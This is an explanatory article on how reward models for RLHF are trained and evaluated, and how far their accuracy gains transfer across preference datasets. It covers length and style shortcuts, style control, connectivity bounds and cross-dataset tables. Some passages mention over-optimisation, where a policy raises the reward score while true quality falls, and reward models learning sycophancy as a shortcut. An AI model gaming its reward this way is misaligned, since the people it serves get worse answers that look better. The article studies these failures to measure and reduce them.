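# Reward-model generalisation across preference datasets, and how far gains on in-house evaluations can be trusted

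## What a reward model is and where its gains are measured

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which somebody has marked one as better, so that better responses get higher numbers. They then use these scores to train a second language model, called the policy, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read and score every response generated during training.

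Developers usually publish a new reward model with figures that show it beating an older one. Those figures raise the questions of whether the new model stays better on other people's preference data and whether the policy trained with it is better. Both questions apply to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes reward models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million comparisons drawn from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. When the team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, built this training into its own RLHF pipeline, it reported gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations, along with improvements on public ones.

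### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs. Datasets differ in where the prompts come from, who or what writes the responses, who compares them and by what rules. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), contractors chose between short summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, mostly used prompts that customers had typed into the company's test interface. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. WorldPM's 15 million pairs required no hired annotators. Each pair holds two answers to the same StackExchange post, and the answer with more net votes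 counts as chosen.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The probability that the chosen response is preferred is then $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 1/1.45$, or about 0.69, which is odds of roughly 2.2 to 1.

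Training lowers the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over the whole dataset $D$:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The example pair contributes −ln 0.69, about 0.37, to the loss. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same two scores would have contributed 1.17. When the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, the loss is only 0.05, so the pair barely changes the model. Most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or correctly by a small margin.

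The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and neither does adding a different amount for each prompt. A score of 1.2 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and average scores from different reward models can't be meaningfully compared. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, while *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled them to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs.

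The formula also assumes that all the judges share one scale of quality. If response A beats B with probability 0.69, and B beats C with probability 0.69, then A must beat C with probability 0.83, because the score differences add up. Annotators with opposed tastes do not fit one scale, so the reward model learns some average of their tastes, weighted by who did the labelling.

### Pairwise accuracy

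The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines pairwise accuracy as the probability that the difference between the model's scores for two responses has the same sign as the difference in their true quality. Only the sign matters, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5.

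Accuracy doesn't measure how large a reward model's errors are. If one model gives four pairs score differences (chosen minus rejected) of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.1, and another gives them 3, 3, 3 and −6, both have an accuracy of 75%. Their average losses are 0.61 and 1.54, because the second model is badly wrong on the pair it misses. Training a policy on the second model's scores would strongly reward whatever caused that error, a risk the accuracy figure doesn't show. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although in its analysis some errors do no harm to policy training and a few speed it up.

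The measure remains in use because it requires only labels of which response is better, not a true quality score, which nobody has. But it is limited by how consistently people label. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that predicts such choices with 72% accuracy does about as well as another contractor would. On pairs with a checkable right answer, such as solutions to a mathematics problem, 72% would be a much weaker result.

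### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the language model. For example, Wang and colleagues tested reward models fine-tuned from WorldPM by drawing 64 responses per prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one.

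Best-of-N sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so, like pairwise accuracy, it doesn't depend on the size of score differences. But it depends on a different part of the ranking. Confusing the fortieth response with the fiftieth has no effect, while a single poor response scored above all the others spoils the result.

The heavier use is RLHF proper, in which the scores change the policy itself. Its objective, which the training algorithm tries to make as large as possible, is

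$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over the training prompts $x$. The first term inside it is the reward model's average score for responses $y$ generated by the policy $\pi$, so training favours whatever the reward model scores highly. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before RLHF. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

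Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is largest for responses that the starting model would almost never have generated. Suppose a response scores 1.2 and its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.20. The log ratio is ln 4, about 1.39, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.14 and the score falls to 1.06. If the probability had instead risen to 0.20 from one in a million, the log ratio would be 12.2 and the penalty 1.22, which cancels the whole score.

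Stiennon and colleagues include the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for generalisation, because a reward model's accuracy on familiar responses does not show how accurate it will be on unfamiliar ones. If the penalty is too weak, the policy reaches a stage, known as over-optimisation, at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

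Best-of-N sampling stays close to the starting model by the same measure. Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence from that model as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 3.2 for 64 responses and 4.5 for 256. One of their policies, trained by reinforcement learning against an early reward model, reached a KL divergence of 250. A reward model can therefore look sound under best-of-N sampling and still fail under RLHF, because RLHF can move the policy much further from the starting model.

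The two algorithms most often used to raise the objective are PPO and GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional model to predict the reward that the policy can expect. Responses that score above the prediction become more likely, the others become less likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each step. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the WorldPM team used, drops the additional model and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so the resulting values are 1.36, 0.54, −0.82 and −1.09. The two algorithms also apply the penalty differently. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at every token (a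 word or piece of a word), while GRPO keeps it as a separate term (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey).

In both algorithms, the spacing of the scores affects what the policy learns, but pairwise accuracy does not measure that spacing. GRPO's division removes the overall scale of the scores for each prompt, but a response that scores far above the other responses to that prompt is still reinforced more strongly than one that scores slightly above them.

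### Four places to report a gain

A developer can measure improvement at four points between the preference data and the finished policy, two for the reward model and two for the policy.

- Held-out pairs from the developer's own preference data. These come from the same source as the training pairs (in-distribution), and the usual figure is pairwise accuracy.
- Public reward-model benchmarks, which anyone can run. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, offer one with 1,865 prompts in six domains. For most of them the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%.
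- The trained policy on in-house tests. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.
- The trained policy on public tests. Some have fixed answers. Others, such as Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, use a language model as the judge.

A gain in one of these places does not guarantee a gain in the next. For example, accuracy can fall between a developer's own preference pairs and somebody else's. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices were used in training, although the prompts, responses and instructions were the same. This drop of nearly three points is larger than the gain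 of about 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues got from doubling their training data. A public benchmark usually changes the labellers, prompts, responses and instructions all at once. Reward models can still transfer to a similar task. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained on Reddit summaries, agreed with labellers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

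A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every ranking wrong. This happens when the accurate model ranks responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to generate, which leaves the algorithm little signal to learn from. The construction is extreme, but Malik and colleagues found a practical counterpart when they trained policies with PPO. Choosing the top scorer on their benchmark does not guarantee a good policy, because the best choice depends on the policy and the training set-up as well. Benchmarks also use fixed responses, mostly from other models, whereas during RLHF the reward model scores on-policy responses, which are drawn from the current policy.

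In-house and public evaluations can give opposite results even when they test the finished policy. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation set. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary language-model training back in. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred the outputs of these models to a common baseline only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT. One reason they suggest is that about 57% of customers' prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for the classification and question answering that public datasets favour.

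## Why a reward model learns the habits of its own dataset

A reward model's training loss measures only how well the model predicts its dataset's preference labels. Better predictions lower the loss, whether the model bases them on how accurate a response is or on how long it is. What the model learns therefore depends on which features distinguish chosen from rejected responses in that dataset.

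### The parts of a preference dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The three factors stand for the choice of prompts $x$, the writing of the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the labelling $\ell$. The prompts, the writers, the annotators and their labelling rules can all change while the dataset keeps the description "helpfulness". Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets of that description:

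| Dataset | Prompts | Source of the label | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | General questions that call for a long answer | Human annotators | 169 tokens |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | Users' upvotes | 236 tokens |
| RLCD | Multi-turn conversations | The instruction given to the model that wrote the response | 45 tokens |

RLCD labels one response in each pair as rejected because of how it was generated, without anyone comparing the two. A language model writes that response under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to recognise what a language model writes when given such an instruction, which may differ from what annoys real users.

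How the responses are generated also limits which preferences annotators can express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels cannot show whether people like formality. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models with high randomness, so its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses with "diverse values", so its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they recommend a luxury or a budget option. Training on PRISM therefore provides little evidence about which of those options people prefer.

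Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of seven datasets to find out what the annotators preferred. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that, in this case, represents the difference between two responses as a few active features, about four out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays constant. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing the request lowers the win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. Slang and informal language raise the win rate by 7 points among Reddit users but lower it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they may be training on contradictory signals.

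These figures are correlations, and the datasets differ in their prompts as well as their annotators. Changing only the labels gives firmer evidence. When Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples in the LMArena data, safety performance on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% without reducing general performance. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, and on the remaining conversations the few active features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. A short list of preferences, different for each dataset, therefore accounts for much of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

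### How a shortcut raises accuracy

A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the labels without tracking response quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes this pattern in preference learning generally. Length is the best-known shortcut. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) also measures lexical diversity, sentiment and sycophancy, which is how far a response agrees with or flatters the user.

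Suppose the longer response wins in 65% of the pairs in dataset A and in 40% of the pairs in dataset B. A scorer that counts words and does nothing else gets 65% on A and 40% on B, where a coin would do better. Real reward models combine length with better evidence, so compare an old model that pays no special attention to length with a new one that leans on it:

| Scorer | Accuracy where the longer response was chosen | Accuracy where the shorter response was chosen | Dataset A | Dataset B |
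|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 65% | 40% |
| Old model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| New model | 85% | 50% | 72.75% | 64% |

The new model's accuracy on A is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 50 = 72.75. On B, assuming that its accuracy within each group stays the same, it is 0.40 × 85 + 0.60 × 50 = 64. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from A would report a gain of nearly 3 points for a model that is 6 points worse on B. Because longer responses win 65% of the pairs in A, each point gained on the "longer" pairs there offsets a loss of up to 1.86 points on the "shorter" ones.

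Singhal and colleagues tested how much real reward models depend on response length. Their three ordinary reward models had accuracies of 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, and their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. When the team balanced the training pairs so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, 61.9% and 73.1%. The balanced WebGPT model did little better than guessing, which suggests that the original had mostly learned to prefer longer responses. But another of the team's interventions reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy on any dataset, so the ordinary models had relied on length more than their accuracy required.

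Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it stayed at 0.62. *Selective Tie Learning* summarises research that may explain why. A model may rely on an attribute because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it tends to occur with features that do make responses better. Balancing the pairs addresses the first cause but can leave the second in place. Another remedy is to add ties to the training data. These are pairs of equal quality that differ in the attribute, so the model can learn from them that the attribute alone should not change the score.

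### WorldPM's reliance on style during training

The large StackExchange-trained reward models of Wang and colleagues show how reliance on a shortcut develops as training goes on. The team measured it with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For each pair, one variable records which response the reward model prefers and the other which response is longer. If $n_{11}$ and $n_{00}$ count the pairs where the two variables agree, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the pairs where they disagree, then

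$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

where a dot stands for a sum over that position. When the order of the two responses is random, this comes to twice the rate of agreement minus one. In dataset A of the example, the annotators picked the longer response 65% of the time, so phi between labels and length is 0.30. The new model picks the longer response in about 73% of pairs, which gives 0.46. It has exaggerated a tendency that was already in its training labels.

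Wang and colleagues found the same exaggeration on held-out StackExchange pairs. Votes correlated with length and, less strongly, with the amount of markdown formatting. The reward models' predictions correlated more strongly with both. This gap tended to shrink with larger models and more training data.

The later improvement came mostly from pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one. Very early in training, the model ranked only 57% of these pairs correctly, compared with 82% of pairs in which the chosen response was longer. Accuracy on the first group then rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the training data, while accuracy on the second stayed roughly level. The model fitted the majority pattern almost at once and learned the exceptions gradually. In the worked example, by contrast, accuracy rose on the majority pairs and fell on the rest. Overall accuracy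 can improve in either case, so telling them apart requires measuring accuracy on each group separately.

Length can also correlate negatively with correctness. In a public set of programming problems, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.62 between a solution being longer and being correct when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the solutions. If the pairs were evenly balanced, the shorter solution would be correct about 81% of the time. For three other models' solutions to the same problems, the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.05. The choice of model alone had made brevity a good predictor of correctness, and the team dropped the Haiku pairs from its test set.

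### Style control

When a reward model and a set of annotators disagree, the cause may be style or content. Style control is a regression that separates the two. For each pair, Wang and colleagues take the difference $D$ between the reward model's two scores and a set of style differences $Z$, one each for length in tokens and for the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Each style difference is relative, so responses of 300 and 200 tokens differ by 100/500, or 0.2, before a further normalisation. The corrected score difference is

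$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

with the probability of the first response winning set to $\sigma(R)$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the labels in the test set. If the annotators there like long answers more than the reward model does, the weight on length comes out positive and makes up the difference, and the errors that remain are more likely to concern content. For the uncontrolled comparison, the team sets $\beta$ to zero and fits only $\alpha$.

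Wang and colleagues applied style control to three test sets that were labelled in different ways. HelpSteer2 uses trained annotators who follow specific guidelines, and it requires several of them to agree. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) collects votes from the public without strict control. In the third set, GPT-4 applies written guidelines. Style control hardly changed the test loss on HelpSteer2, but it changed the loss on the other two sets considerably. That change grew with model size and training data, as WorldPM came to depend less on style. The team attributes HelpSteer2's stability to its careful annotation, which is plausible, although the three sets also differ in their prompts and responses.

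Style control also revealed a benefit of model size that the raw figures had hidden. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Even with style control, the loss did not fall with more training data. The team suspects that forum votes conflict with these annotators' tastes in other ways too, and notes that the correction covers only length and markdown, not emotional or cultural preferences.

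Style control can change the size of a measured gain and even its direction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on HelpSteer2 with and without WorldPM's forum training, then tested them on chat responses with inserted factual errors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, forum training raised accuracy from 51.9% to 65.1% without style control. With style control, the figures were 78.3% and 82.2%, so the gain shrank from 13 points to 4. Most of the raw gain came from relying less on style, and a smaller part came from detecting errors better. At 72 billion parameters, forum training lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 76.0% without style control but raised it from 81.0% to 82.2% with it, though changes this small could be due to chance.

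Both versions of the figure are useful. The raw figure is relevant to policy training, which uses the model's scores without first correcting for style preferences. The controlled figure estimates how well the model would judge responses if its style preferences matched the annotators'. This estimate is slightly too high because the correction uses the test labels.

### Margins and connectivity

Length is only one of many attributes a reward model can use as a shortcut, and a developer can't list them all in advance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general account of when a reward model trained on one set of pairs will rank another set correctly. It shows that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores that come closest to the preferences in the data, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs.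 Comparisons that never occur have no weight, so the training data do not directly constrain the model's scores on them.

Part of their explanation is that wide margins make a dataset easier to learn from. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. If the margin is 0.8, the model can misjudge it by anything less than 0.8 and still put the right response first, whereas a margin of 0.1 allows only errors smaller than 0.1.

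Connectivity measures whether the training pairs cover the distinctions that the test pairs require. Take two candidate reward models, $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. For training pairs $P$ and test pairs $Q$, connectivity is

$$\lambda(P, Q) = \inf_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

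The numerator is how much the two models disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree on the test pairs. The infimum gives the worst case, in which two models look nearly identical in training and very different in the test. If the two responses in every training pair had the same length, two reward models that differ only in how much they reward length would agree on all of those pairs. The training data could not distinguish the two models, and connectivity to a test set with varied lengths would be zero.

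Pukdee and colleagues combine both ingredients in a lower bound on accuracy. It holds with high probability, on the assumption that the Bradley–Terry formula is right and that the model is able to represent the true scores:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda}\right]$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true margin of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks as the number of training pairs increases. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second term is a penalty for estimation error, and it doubles when connectivity halves.

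In a simulation with 16 items and known true scores, the team varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity was about 4 when rejected responses came from nearly the whole range of quality. It dropped to 0.03 when they were almost always poor and to 0.006 when almost always excellent. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

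The team then turned to real data. They trained simple reward models, each a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety. SHP contains Reddit data, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four reward models faced the same test pairs from UltraFeedback:

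| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF were about 4 points less accurate than those trained on SHP, although both datasets had larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to coverage. Comparing safe and unsafe replies teaches a model to separate those clearly, but teaches it little about which of two harmless answers to an ordinary request is better. SHP's Reddit exchanges are more varied and cover more of the distinctions in UltraFeedback, despite their jokes and slang. Models trained on UltraFeedback itself were the most accurate, and that dataset had the largest margin and the second-highest connectivity.

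Four datasets are weak evidence for such a conclusion, and the fit is loose, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but did no worse than HH-RLHF. The margins in the table come from the trained reward models because the true margins are unknown. Connectivity is defined to be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set was far below 1, so the estimates are probably better for comparing datasets than as absolute quantities. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model, not with people.

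### Differences that are not errors

Some of the patterns a reward model learns from its dataset reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and users sometimes ask for a long answer. On StackExchange, longer replies tend to receive somewhat more votes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that longer replies reflect more effort. A correction that removed every effect of length would also discard this information about what people prefer.

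Wang and colleagues go further and argue that apparent contradictions in forum votes are genuine preferences, not noise. They used an existing reward model to find StackExchange pairs where it disagreed with the votes, then trained new models on those pairs alone. The new models scored 16% to 20% on the original RewardBench, far below chance, so they had learned consistent but reversed preferences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pairs were selected for having labels that contradict the existing model's preferences. Training on them would produce reversed preferences even if the votes had been random.

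Evidence from individual annotators is more persuasive. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each annotator to learn how much that person cared about particular subjective features. These personal weights improved predictions of the same person's other choices, which would not have happened if the differences between annotators were random mistakes. When annotators differ consistently, a reward model that fits one group well will lose accuracy on another group's labels, and more training data from the first group will not close the gap.

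## How well reward models transfer from one preference dataset to another

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models lost nearly three points of accuracy when only the labellers changed, and a new dataset usually brings new prompts, responses and labelling rules as well. Early researchers could hardly measure the resulting loss of accuracy because they had few other datasets to test on. Wang and colleagues point out that Askell and colleagues, who proposed pre-training reward models on forum votes in 2021, had only about 5,000 human-labelled pairs for fine-tuning and tested on held-out pairs from the same source. Dozens of public preference datasets now exist, so researchers can train on one and test on another.

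### The cost of changing datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They then tested every model on all three datasets in its category, without training it on the other two.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Mean length of chosen response | Pairs where the longer response was chosen |
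|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Human choices between two responses | 56 tokens | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 389 tokens | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings on several criteria | 275 tokens | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Human choices between two responses | 38 tokens | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons of safer and less safe responses | 82 tokens | 38% |
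| RAIL | Ratings on several responsible-AI criteria | 47 tokens | 34% |

Within each category the share in the last column is fairly stable, so a simple preference for longer or shorter responses would transfer without much loss. The reward models transferred less well than that. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on one dataset's original labels:

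| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
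| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Scores can be compared fairly within a column, where all the models are tested on the same pairs. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 18 points higher on RAIL than on Anthropic Harmless, but only because RAIL's pairs are easier. A model trained on RAIL scores slightly higher on those pairs.

A model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.7 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Le and colleagues report an average loss of 5.2 points across Llama and Qwen models and all combinations of training and test data. Based on their accuracies, the average loss is much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). Annotators may agree more about what is dangerous than about what is useful, although the individual harmlessness losses vary widely.

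Transfer also depends on direction, so a good result from one dataset to another is weak evidence of a good result in reverse. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, the model trained on RAIL beats the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7 points, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. But the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF loses 10 points on RAIL.

These datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so the experiment can't show which of these differences causes the losses. But it shows that two datasets both called "helpful" can be about 12 points apart even when a model learns from clean labels.

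### Gains that do not travel

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learns from the original labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student learns only from those labels. In terms of transfer, the teacher corresponds to the old reward model and the student to the new one. All accuracies are means over three seeds.

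Write $A_w(S,T)$ for the accuracy of the teacher trained on dataset $S$ and tested on dataset $T$, and $A_m(S,T)$ for the student's. The team reports three measures:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{out-of-distribution gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{net transfer score} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max(0,\,-\text{raw gain})$$

The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy that the student lost on its home dataset. For example, one Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74.03% at home and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained with SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes reasons and the smaller one picks the label, scored 58.36% and 62.91% on the same two datasets. Relative to the teacher, its raw gain at home is −15.67 points and its out-of-distribution gain is 9.95, so its net transfer score is 9.95 − 15.67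 = −5.72. By convention, the score gives equal weight to a point lost at home and a point gained elsewhere, so a developer who cares mostly about other people's data might still choose this student.

A Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset (73.28% to 71.80%), but the gain carried over to only one of two outside datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the student led by 2.05 points. On RAIL, it led by 0.52 points (83.25% to 82.73%), which is smaller than the teacher's variation between seeds (0.77).

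The same case shows that the home test, Anthropic Harmless, can miss differences in how well models transfer. An identical 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original human labels scored 72.72% on Anthropic Harmless, slightly below the student trained on the teacher's labels. On RAIL it scored 87.46%, more than 4 points above that student.

Selecting a model by home accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice. Le and colleagues trained two further Llama students on HelpSteer3. One copied the teacher's labels, and the other had an added loss term that encouraged confident predictions, intended to make it copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

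| Student | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Added confidence term | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |

The student with the better home score does nearly 7 points worse than the other on Anthropic Helpful and 3 points worse on UltraFeedback. This reversal didn't occur when UltraFeedback was the home dataset for the same two methods, as copying then did better both at home and on the two outside sets.

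A gain can look far larger than it is when it is reported as a percentage of a small gap. Research on weak-to-strong training often reports how much of the gap between the teacher and a fully supervised model the student closes. One Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF closed 1,537.5% of that gap but scored only 1.23 points higher than its teacher. The teacher had scored 87.97% and the fully supervised model 88.05%, so the gap was 0.08 points. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 0.39 points lower than its teacher.

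### The best training data depends on the test

With only three datasets in a category, a single odd one can dominate the result. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, offer a much wider comparison. Their team at Skywork AI trained a reward model in the same way on each of 39 public preference datasets, and once more on all the data combined. It then ran every model on seven public benchmarks. Five of the forty rows show the range:

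| Training data | Mean | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture | 69.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| All data combined | 68.9 | 79.5 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 64.0 |
| Magpie Llama 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 72.1 | 59.7 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Arena 55K | 62.5 | 75.0 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
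| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 44.8 | 51.3 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

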